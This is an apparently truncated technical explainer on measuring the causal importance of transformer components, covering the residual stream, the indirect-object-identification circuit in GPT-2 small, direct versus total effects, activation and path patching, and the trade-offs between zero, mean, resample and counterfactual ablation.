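# Causal importance of transformer components: residual-stream circuits, self-repair and redundancy

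## The residual stream, circuits and the example used throughout

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. Much of their work is finding which parts of the network matter for a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The usual test is to disable one part, run the model on the same text and measure how much worse the output gets. This test is unreliable for transformers because other parts often make up for the missing one, several parts may do the same job, and disabling a part can push the network into a state that never arises in ordinary use. These problems all stem from the way a transformer builds up its output.

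### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. Many experiments on this subject use GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token's identity and its position in the text. Twelve layers then modify these vectors one after another, and each layer has two parts.

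The first part is a set of attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. Only these heads move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's position, which is called attending to it. The head then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at these positions and multiplies it by an output matrix to produce its output. The queries and keys therefore determine where a head copies from, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies.

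The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a nonlinear function to it, and contributes its own fixed vector, scaled by the result.

Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built on this fact a way of analysing transformers that much later work has adopted. They call the running total at each position the residual stream, and they describe heads and MLP layers as reading from the stream and writing back to it. The stream itself does no processing. Standard accounts of attention join the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by a single matrix, which hides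 the individual heads; Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, gives exactly the same output as a plain sum of separate head outputs. Leaving constant bias terms aside, the final state of the stream at any position is therefore

r = e + Σ h + Σ m

where e is the embedding, the first sum runs over the outputs of all the heads and the second over the outputs of all the MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the word component for anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

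*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the same additive update equation for a present-day transformer. Models differ in the order of operations within a layer. In GPT-2, the MLP layer reads the stream after the heads of the same layer have written to it. In the Pythia models, another family common in this research, the heads and the MLP layer run in parallel on the same input, so no other component comes after the heads of the last layer.

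Before a component reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation S, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, a popular alternative, omits the subtraction and the offset and divides by the root mean square instead. The division is the only nonlinear step in either version. Elhage and colleagues fold everything else into the neighbouring weight matrices and treat the division as a scaling factor that varies with the input.

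After the last layer the model normalises once more, and a matrix called the unembedding turns the result into one raw score per vocabulary token, the logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, which yields probabilities. Write u(t) for the row of the unembedding that belongs to token t, with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in. Then

logit(t) = [ u(t)·e + Σ u(t)·h + Σ u(t)·m ] / S + constant

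and every head and every MLP layer has an entry of its own in the score of every token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold the scaling factor at the value it took in the ordinary run, which makes each of these entries a linear function of the component's output.

Adding the same amount to all logits does not change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. Researchers therefore tend to use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, and it splits into one entry per component just as a single logit does, with u(right) − u(wrong) in place of u(t). It is also a more practical measure than the probability of the right answer. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap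 a component's output for its value on another prompt, most effects of such swaps are linear and additive in the logits. Probability is exponential in the logits, and it exaggerates effects near a threshold while hiding effects elsewhere.

### What the sum leaves open

The formula correctly gives each component's entry in the logit difference on this run, but ranking components by these entries does not fully establish their importance. Each component computes its output from the stream as earlier components have left it, so the terms of the sum are not independent.

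Suppose, as an invented example, that head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later head B adds 0.5, but B reads what A wrote and would have added 2.0 if A had written nothing. Summing the contributions in the intact model credits A with 2.0 of the 2.5 total, but removing A lowers the total by only 0.5, to 2.0. Both numbers are correct. The 2.0 is A's direct contribution, and the 0.5 is the effect of removing A after B compensates. The contributions in the intact model don't show that B would compensate.

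A component can also contribute almost nothing directly to the logits even though the behaviour depends on it. Elhage and colleagues found the standard example in two-layer transformers without MLPs. The second layer of these models contains induction heads, which continue repeated text. If the sequence "A B" has appeared and "A" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises its logit. It can find that "B" only because a head in the first layer has already written, at each position, which token came just before. The first head affects the logits by changing the second head's keys, and a list of direct contributions does not include this effect. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of dependence composition, and distinguish three types by whether the earlier head changes the later head's queries, keys or values.

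They also noticed two complications for later work on removing components. A head may give a token zero weight simply because another head already attends to that token and performs the needed function. And some neurons and heads appear to clear the stream by reading what an earlier component wrote and writing its negative. If so, an early component's output may be large but mostly gone by the time the model computes its logits. The scaling factor S also depends on the whole of r, so changing one term rescales all the others.

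### Circuits and the IOI task

Components affect one another, so an explanation of a behaviour has to include their connections as well as their individual contributions. Researchers treat one run of the model, from input to logits, as a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another's input. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. The idea comes from *Zoom In* (2020), a study of image models in which the nodes were features, meaning interpretable directions in the network's internal space. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a coarser version with whole components as nodes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit more loosely, as a set of components that causally contribute to a behaviour, and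 doesn't mention edges.

Testing a circuit requires running it alone. Wang and colleagues do this by ablating every node outside the circuit, which means replacing those nodes' outputs during the run with values that should carry no relevant information. Ablation is therefore used both to find a circuit and to define what it means for the circuit to perform a task, so any flaw in ablation as a test affects both.

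The behaviour that Wang and colleagues chose to explain is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt runs:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Both figures compare only the two names and ignore every other word the model could predict. Among all possible next words, the right name had a mean probability of 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which counts a success only when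 the right name is the model's top prediction, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent.

You can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that together do something close to this, and they sorted the heads into seven groups. Heads are usually written as layer.head, with both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

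| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Write, at the word after the first "John", which token preceded it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition by way of the previous-token heads and write a similar signal |
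| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in the intact model, but help to supply the right name when the name movers are absent |

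The evidence for the name movers is good. At the last position, their average attention weight on the indirect object is 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, then checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95 percent of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative name movers pass the same test when the sign of their output is reversed. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads protect the model from large losses when its prediction is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later gave a more exact account, in which both heads lower the logit of a token that the model is already on course to predict.

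The four S-inhibition heads are an example, in a real model, of an effect that the sum leaves out. Only a few heads in the final layers write strongly for or against the right name, and the S-inhibition heads are not among them. Yet Wang and colleagues reversed the model's answer by running it on the ordinary prompt and replacing these four heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt where Mary does the giving. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers now attended to "John" and copied it.

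Wang and colleagues explained only the attention heads, not the MLP layers. The model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but it could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP layer after the first. GPT-2 small is also orders of magnitude smaller than current models, and the task covers one sentence pattern, a small part of what even this model does. Wang and colleagues defended the choice by comparing it to model organisms in biology, where close study of one species reveals phenomena that also exist in others. Few circuits have a documented set of backups against which to check a new method, and researchers still use this one. Gong and colleagues tested their ideas on it in July 2026, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) did the same in October.

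The table includes the backup name movers because of an unexpected result in an ablation experiment. The three name movers appear to produce the answer, because they make the largest positive contributions to the logit difference, attend to the right word, and copy it. Wang and colleagues ablated all three together to check that they had not missed any other name movers. The logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads had changed their output. Either the heads that write the answer hardly matter to it, or removing a component does not measure how much it matters.

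## Direct effect and total effect

The name movers' large contributions and the small effect of ablating them come from two different measurements. McGrath and colleagues matched each measurement to a quantity from causal inference, the study of what happens to a system when someone sets one of its variables by hand. Neural networks are unusually easy to study this way because researchers know exactly how each component's output depends on earlier outputs, and can overwrite any value and rerun the model as often as they like. The main difficulty is that the individual variables have no obvious meaning.

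### Three effects

Let x be the prompt, Z the component under study and Y the output of interest, such as the logit of the correct answer. On an ordinary run, Z takes the value z and the output is Y(x). The notation do(Z = z′) means overwriting Z with z′, whatever value the earlier components would have given it. Let M be all the other components and M(x) their values on the ordinary run.

The total effect of changing z to z′ is

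TE = Y(x | do(Z = z′)) − Y(x)

Everything downstream of Z recomputes, so this is what an ablation measures. The direct effect is

DE = Y(x | do(Z = z′, M = M(x))) − Y(x)

To measure a component's direct effect, the experimenter changes its output and holds every other component at its original value, so the change can reach the model's output only directly along the residual stream. Only attention heads move information between positions, so a component must write at the last position to have a direct effect on the next-token prediction.

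For the indirect effect, Z keeps its original value while the other components take new values M̃:

IE = Y(x | do(Z = z, M = M̃)) − Y(x)

McGrath and colleagues' formula takes M̃ from a run on a different prompt. But they also describe the indirect effect as the complement of the direct effect, which fits better if M̃ holds the values that the other components take when only Z has changed. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. This definition agrees with McGrath and colleagues' formula if M̃ holds those values and the output is a plain sum of contributions.

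An invented example shows how the three effects are related. An early head adds 1.0 to the correct answer's logit. A later unit reads the head's output and adds −0.7 to the same logit in response. The other components contribute 2.0 regardless of the head's output. The experimenter replaces the head's output with zero.

| Run | Head | Later unit | Others | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
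| Ordinary | 1.0 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | |
| Head zeroed, everything else held | 0 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | −1.0 (direct effect) |
| Head zeroed, everything else recomputed | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 (total effect) |
| Head kept, later unit as it would be without the head | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +0.7 (indirect effect) |

The signs are those of a removal. In size, the head's direct effect is 1.0 and its total effect is 0.3.

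Whether the direct or the total effect is the right measure of the head's importance depends on the question. The direct effect is how much the head itself contributed to the answer's logit on this run. The total effect is how much that logit would fall if the head were removed and the rest of the model still ran. An engineer who wants to delete the head to save computation needs the total effect, 0.3. A researcher tracing where the answer's logit comes from needs the direct effect, 1.0, and the −0.7 that separates it from the total.

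A component can also have a small direct effect and a large total effect. The S-inhibition heads, for example, write almost nothing towards either name, but the model's answer depends on them. McGrath and colleagues say that, in general, components inside a circuit have high indirect effects and those at its end have high direct effects. In the language model Chinchilla 7B, they found that direct and total effects disagreed at most layers.

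The direct and total effects together don't determine what the later unit did. The head would also have a direct effect of 1.0 and a total effect of 0.3 if the later unit wrote nothing while the head was working and added 0.7 when it was gone. McGrath and colleagues separate the two cases with a toy model, y = a + f, in which a is the early signal and f is the later response. In erasure, a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote, so f = −a and y is zero with or without a. In the backup case, f is zero while a has its normal value and supplies that value when a is missing, so y stays at the full signal. The total effect is zero in both cases. This fairly describes the early signal's influence on the answer under erasure, because the signal doesn't reach the output even in the intact model. With a backup, the signal does reach the output, so the total effect understates its influence.

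### Direct logit attribution

Measuring a direct effect as defined would take a separate run for every component, with all the others frozen. The additive structure of the residual stream makes these runs unnecessary. With S held at its value from the ordinary run, replacing one head's output h with h̃ changes a single term in the formula for the logit of token t, and the rest cancels:

DE = u(t)·(h̃ − h) / S

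If h̃ is zero, the direct effect is −u(t)·h / S, which is the head's contribution to the logit with its sign reversed. A researcher can therefore run the model once, save every component's output and take the dot product of each with the answer's unembedding direction, a method called direct logit attribution. When the replacement comes from another prompt, it makes a small contribution of its own, which McGrath and colleagues consider negligible if that prompt doesn't favour the same answer.

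The result is exact only while S stays fixed, but a real removal also changes S. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* includes part of that change by subtracting the component's old output from the stream just before the final normalisation, adding the new output, and then applying the normalisation.

### Patching in two directions

The total effect has no such shortcut. It also depends on the value that replaces the component's output, and activation patching takes that value from a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris".

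In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt, inserts a component's value from the corrupted prompt and checks whether "Rome" loses ground. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, inserts the clean value and checks whether "Rome" comes back. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give the formulas. With x for the clean prompt and x′ for the corrupted one, they are

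noising = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x′))

denoising = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x′, Z(x′))

where the first argument is the prompt the model runs on and the second is the source of Z's value. The noising formula is McGrath and colleagues' total effect with the sign reversed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues nevertheless call it a natural indirect effect, because they treat the prompt as the cause and the component as a route from the prompt to the output. McGrath and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause. The experiment is the same, so a reader comparing papers has to check which convention each one follows.

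Noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose components A and B feed into C, which alone connects to the output and fires only when A and B are both present. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C instead needs just one of A and B, denoising finds all three, while noising finds only C because noising A or B leaves the other clean. Backup heads resemble this second case. Noising correctly shows that A wasn't necessary, but that doesn't mean A was doing nothing.

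A successful denoising experiment finds a cross-section of the circuit through which all the relevant information passes, but it can miss the components that produced this information. The guide gives the hypothetical example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, whereas denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps.

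*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common practice of calling patched components "the" mechanism when patching them changes the behaviour. Such a result doesn't rule out that another set of components could shift the output equally well, or that the output would have been the same without the first set. As a practical remedy, the paper suggests patching in both directions, a step it takes from the guide.

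Both directions also depend on the choice of prompts, because a patch reveals only components that respond to the difference between them. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks about Joe Biden, patching will find components that handle the person but miss those that determine that the answer should be a country, since the latter have the same values on both prompts. A denoising patch can also raise the logit difference without restoring anything. The model tends to favour the wrong answer strongly on the corrupted prompt, so a patch that only damages the model may lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. The guide advises checking the two logits separately.

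### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything downstream. In the worked example, it gives the total effect of 0.3 but can't separate the head's direct effect of 1.0 from the later unit's contribution of −0.7. Path patching sends the change only along chosen connections. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the IOI circuit, working backwards from the logits.

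"Interpretability in the Wild" measures the importance of the connection between a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers, which can be the inputs of later heads or the final state of the residual stream. It first runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and saves all the activations. It then reruns the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the altered prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values, and records what would reach the receivers. In a final run on the original prompt, it gives the receivers these recorded inputs and recomputes everything after them. The importance of the connection is the resulting change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

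When Wang and colleagues used the final state of the stream as the receiver, three heads caused a large drop and two caused a large rise. They called the first group name movers and the second negative name movers. They then used the name movers' queries as the receivers and found the four S-inhibition heads.

Wang and colleagues freeze the heads but recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation, so their "direct" effect includes routes through MLPs. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect excludes these routes. In the worked example, both definitions give 1.0 if the later unit is an attention head. If it is an MLP layer, McGrath and colleagues' definition still gives 1.0 but Wang and colleagues' gives 0.3. Direct effects from different papers are comparable only if the same parts of the model were frozen. Vaidyanathan and colleagues freeze only some of the downstream components, which they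 call witnesses, so they measure something between the direct and total effects.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁, each adding its output to the stream, computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input appears four times in this expression, once for each path from input to output:

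f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

A researcher can test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output by feeding a different prompt into x₃ alone and checking whether the result changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this is a deterministic version of the path-specific effect defined by Judea Pearl.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the simplest account, an induction head takes its keys from a previous-token head and its queries and values directly from the token embeddings. To test this account, they replaced the input on every other path into the induction heads and compared the model's loss, its prediction error on the actual next token, with that of the intact model. On their scale, 100 percent means the same loss on every example, and 0 percent means that the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads. The simple account scored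 28.2 percent. Adding paths on which other first-layer heads process the same few tokens raised the score to 48.6 percent. The connections in the simple account are real, but they explain much less of the behaviour than a diagram of two heads suggests.

### Erasure in GELU-4L

Direct logit attribution gives a component full credit for what it wrote, even if later components remove it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) showed this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. The paper studied head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2). The head's function isn't entirely clear, though it resembles heads that carry information about position.

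To follow the head's output through the model, they used a projection ratio. If b is the vector that L0H2 wrote and a is the state of the residual stream at some later point, the ratio is

PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

A projection ratio of 1 means the residual stream still contains all of b, and 0 means nothing is left in b's direction. Across 300 prompts from the training data, with 1,024 positions each, the median ratio rose to about 1 when L0H2 wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1 and fell to about 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of these heads wrote in the direction opposite to b. Their combined projection ratio had a median of −0.903, so they removed about 90% of what L0H2 had written.

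Dao and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2's output or writing a fixed vector that happened to point the other way. They subtracted L0H2's output from the value inputs of the layer 2 heads and left it in place for every other component. The six heads then largely stopped removing L0H2's output, so they had been responding to it.

Dao and colleagues then built four prompts designed to make direct logit attribution misleading. One was "I went to university at Michigan", for which the model gives "State" a logit 1.89 higher than "University". On all four, L0H2 appeared to contribute substantially and directly to the token with the higher logit. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, its apparent contribution barely changed, so it can't have depended much on what the prompt said. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions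 of the other heads that scored highest on these prompts.

The unchanged score alone doesn't prove that the contribution was illusory, since a head could raise a token's logit by the same amount on every prompt. The evidence of removal completes the argument. The four prompts show that the method can mislead, but not how often it does so elsewhere, because Dao and colleagues designed them to show this and studied only one head of one small model.

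A defender of direct logit attribution can reply that the arithmetic is still exact. L0H2 did write the amount attributed to it, and the heads that removed it have negative entries in the same sum. McGrath and colleagues note more generally that every change in a logit is ultimately some component's direct effect. On this view, the mistake is reading one entry without the entries that offset it.

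The reply is correct but hard to act on, because the list of direct contributions doesn't show which entries cancel each other. Over roughly 30,000 positions, the correlation between L0H2's direct contribution and the combined contribution of the six heads was only −0.159, possibly because those heads also do unrelated work. It strengthened to −0.716 once Dao and colleagues isolated the part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2. Finding the cancellations therefore requires analyzing the connections between components, which direct logit attribution was supposed to make unnecessary.

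*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tested direct logit attribution as a way of finding circuits in a transformer that does symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data points. The resulting circuits were consistently larger than those found by patching and contained many more components than necessary. The researchers also had no principled way to decide how large a component's contribution should be for it to count. Erasure could account for some of the excess, since a component can score highly even when later ones cancel its output, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

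*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) favours direct logit attribution over patching for finding the heads that settle a conflict between contradictory worked examples in a prompt. Earlier heads encode the conflict, and patching clean values into them removes it, so they show up as false positives. Direct logit attribution leaves the conflict in place and measures what each head writes towards the answer. The earlier heads are false positives only because the study was looking for heads that settle the conflict. If the aim were to measure what the final answer depends on, patching would be right to include them.

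## What it means to remove a component

To ablate a component of a running transformer, such as a head, the experimenter has to replace its output with some other vector, because later components read a sum that includes a term for it. Researchers use several different replacement vectors, and the choice can change both the size of the measured total effect and which heads look important.

### Four kinds of ablation

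Suppose a head outputs a single number, x. The data contain four equally common kinds of prompt, on which the head outputs 1, 4, 6 and 9, so its average output is 5. A downstream unit reads x and computes max(0, x − 3). On the prompt under study, the head outputs 6, so the unit outputs 3.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average output over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, called the donor, which is drawn at random.

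| Ablation | Head | Unit | What the experiment compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | The head's output here with no output at all |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | The head's output here with its average output |
| Resample (this donor gives 4) | 4 | 1 | The head's output here with its output on an unrelated prompt |

The unit loses 3, 1 or 2, and each figure is correct for a different question. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from that mean on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt can therefore look vital under zero ablation but will always look irrelevant under mean ablation.

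The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over IOI sentences with other names, which preserves the information those sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Averaging over ordinary text would remove much of that information too.

Counterfactual-prompt ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a second prompt, which the researcher writes to differ from the original only in a chosen respect. This is the noising form of activation patching, so it finds only components that respond to what the researcher changed. In the Colosseum example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, patching from an Italian version of the prompt would find the components that represent the language instead of the landmark. In IOI, changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters the indirect object, and changing all the names removes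 everything specific to them. The guide recommends small changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit.

Li and Janson (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the current prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Counterfactual-prompt ablation is partial, because the replacement is the head's output on a prompt that shares most of its words with the original, and that output may still help the model.

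Even zero ablation can be implemented incorrectly. In GPT-2, the experimenter has to zero a head's slice of the concatenated head outputs before multiplying them by the output matrix. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed the slice after the multiplication, when each entry already mixed contributions from all twelve heads in the layer. Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a repeated sequence of four words. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap.

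### The off-distribution argument

The main objection to ablation is that it can put a model into a state that no input would produce. Training adjusted the weights only on states that inputs do produce, so nothing in training made the model behave sensibly in others. A drop in performance may therefore be partly a reaction to the strange state, in which case it overstates the component's contribution. Similarly, later components that seem to compensate for a missing head may be reacting to an unnatural input. Rushing and Nanda found that even the final normalisation shifts more often under zero ablation than under resampling.

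The premise about unnatural states is well supported. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, and the invented head never outputs either 0 or its own mean of 5. Combining natural values can also produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* for patches that replace some coordinates of a state. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a state r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. The same happens with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. Resampling a head similarly adds its output on one prompt to the other heads' outputs on another.

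An unnatural state does not necessarily produce a misleading result. Grant and colleagues point out that a change is harmless to most claims if it lies in directions that the downstream computation ignores. The invented head never outputs −5, but the unit would respond to −5 exactly as it does to 1. A change is dangerous when it activates a pathway the model never uses on real inputs, because the experiment can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

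Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognise the dangerous cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and they could be switched off to see which interventions had relied on them. Distance from the nearest natural activation, the obvious warning sign, did not work. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful interventions.

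Liu and Chen's own test restricts each later neuron to the range it has on ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test worked well when a planted pathway pushed single neurons out of their range, but much less reliably when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a recent and larger model, the figure reached about 30 percent for one method, which searched for directions to patch but was not allowed to use those that normally carry the answer. Such artefacts are possible but look rare in the older models, although the test can miss unnatural combinations. Liu and Chen tried to switch the model to a different answer in all these experiments, so the results are weaker evidence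 about ablating a head.

Liu and Chen's results cast doubt on the common safeguard of checking that altered activations stay close to the originals in direction and length. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses this check to defend its experiments on the model Gemma 3. The check rules out gross disruption, but not the possibility that the altered activations act through a wrong pathway.

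Another check is to repeat the experiment with a different ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 percent under zero ablation and 36.3 percent under mean ablation, while zeroing five random heads reduced it by about 6 percent. If the damage had come mainly from zero being an unusual output for a head, mean ablation should have done much less harm, and zeroing random heads should have done much more.

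Huang also used random heads as a control. Removing the five top-ranked heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But removing the same five heads also affected an unrelated arithmetic task, and in a larger repeat their extra effect on the copying task was no longer distinguishable from chance. Some of the damage may therefore have been general disruption, although these heads clearly mattered more than most.

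### Studies of corruption and metric

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) provides the best direct evidence that a corruption can disrupt a known circuit. It compares two ways of corrupting the prompt for denoising. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones so that the prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

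Earlier work using noise had traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL to the early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak, near layer 16, when they used noise, but it was barely visible with word replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored together. They didn't conclude that the noise results were false. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, word replacement gave clearer results than noise.

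Zhang and Nanda looked for a cause in the IOI circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the name movers showed the same pattern with the names swapped. When noise was added to that word instead, they split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs then brought back the whole logit difference after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently done more than remove the information about which name was repeated. With noise, head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that normally helps with the task, appeared to harm performance. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and recommended word replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists.

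The results also depend on which words the experimenter corrupts. Changing the second "John" failed to reveal most of the name movers, but changing the two earlier names revealed all three with nearly every method.

The same study found a flaw in using probability as the measure. After word replacement, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a negative name mover lowers that probability by at most 0.03, so head 11.10 went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit and revealed the head. Log-probability has no lower limit either, but it levels off once the right answer is the model's top choice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises computing several measures and relying most on the logit difference when they disagree.

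Accuracy is the crudest measure of an ablation's effect. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small answered none of the addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its score. It completed 99.5 percent of the copying sequences correctly, but removing a head could greatly reduce its confidence without changing its top choice. Ablations changed log-probability on both tasks.

### Resampling and smaller changes

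Concern about unnatural states has changed how researchers remove components. *Explaining the Explainer*, for example, avoids zeros and noise and uses only averages, activations from other inputs and activations of a closely related token. Resampling, which inserts a component's activation from another input, guarantees a value that the component really produces, but the value may not combine naturally with the model's other activations. Resampling can also introduce misleading information. A name mover's output from another prompt may promote "Alice" in a sentence about Mary and John, and the logit difference would then reflect both the loss of "Mary" and the added signal for "Alice".

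Li and Janson call these two effects deletion, which removes information about the current prompt, and spoofing, which inserts wrong information. Only deletion measures what the component was contributing. The wrong information inserted by spoofing may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or may contradict what other components have written.

Another reply is to change the component less. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how much the noising and denoising estimates of a component's effect can differ. The limit is the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses the component changes, and how sharply the downstream function curves. The first two are small when the prompts are similar.

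Their measurements on GPT-2 small fit this. They ranked all the heads by noising and again by denoising, then correlated the two rankings. For prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on IOI fell to 0.15.

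Agreement between the methods is useful, but a small change shows only how the unit responds near the head's current output. Lowering the invented head's output from 6 to 5.9 lowers the unit by 0.1. Extrapolating to an output of zero predicts that the unit will fall by 6, but it can fall by only 3. Li and Janson object to gradient-based importance measures for the same reason. Ahmad and colleagues instead treat all ablations as points on one scale of doses.

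### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to settle the choice of replacement by asking how well the model could have done without the component. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that does the least harm on average over the task:

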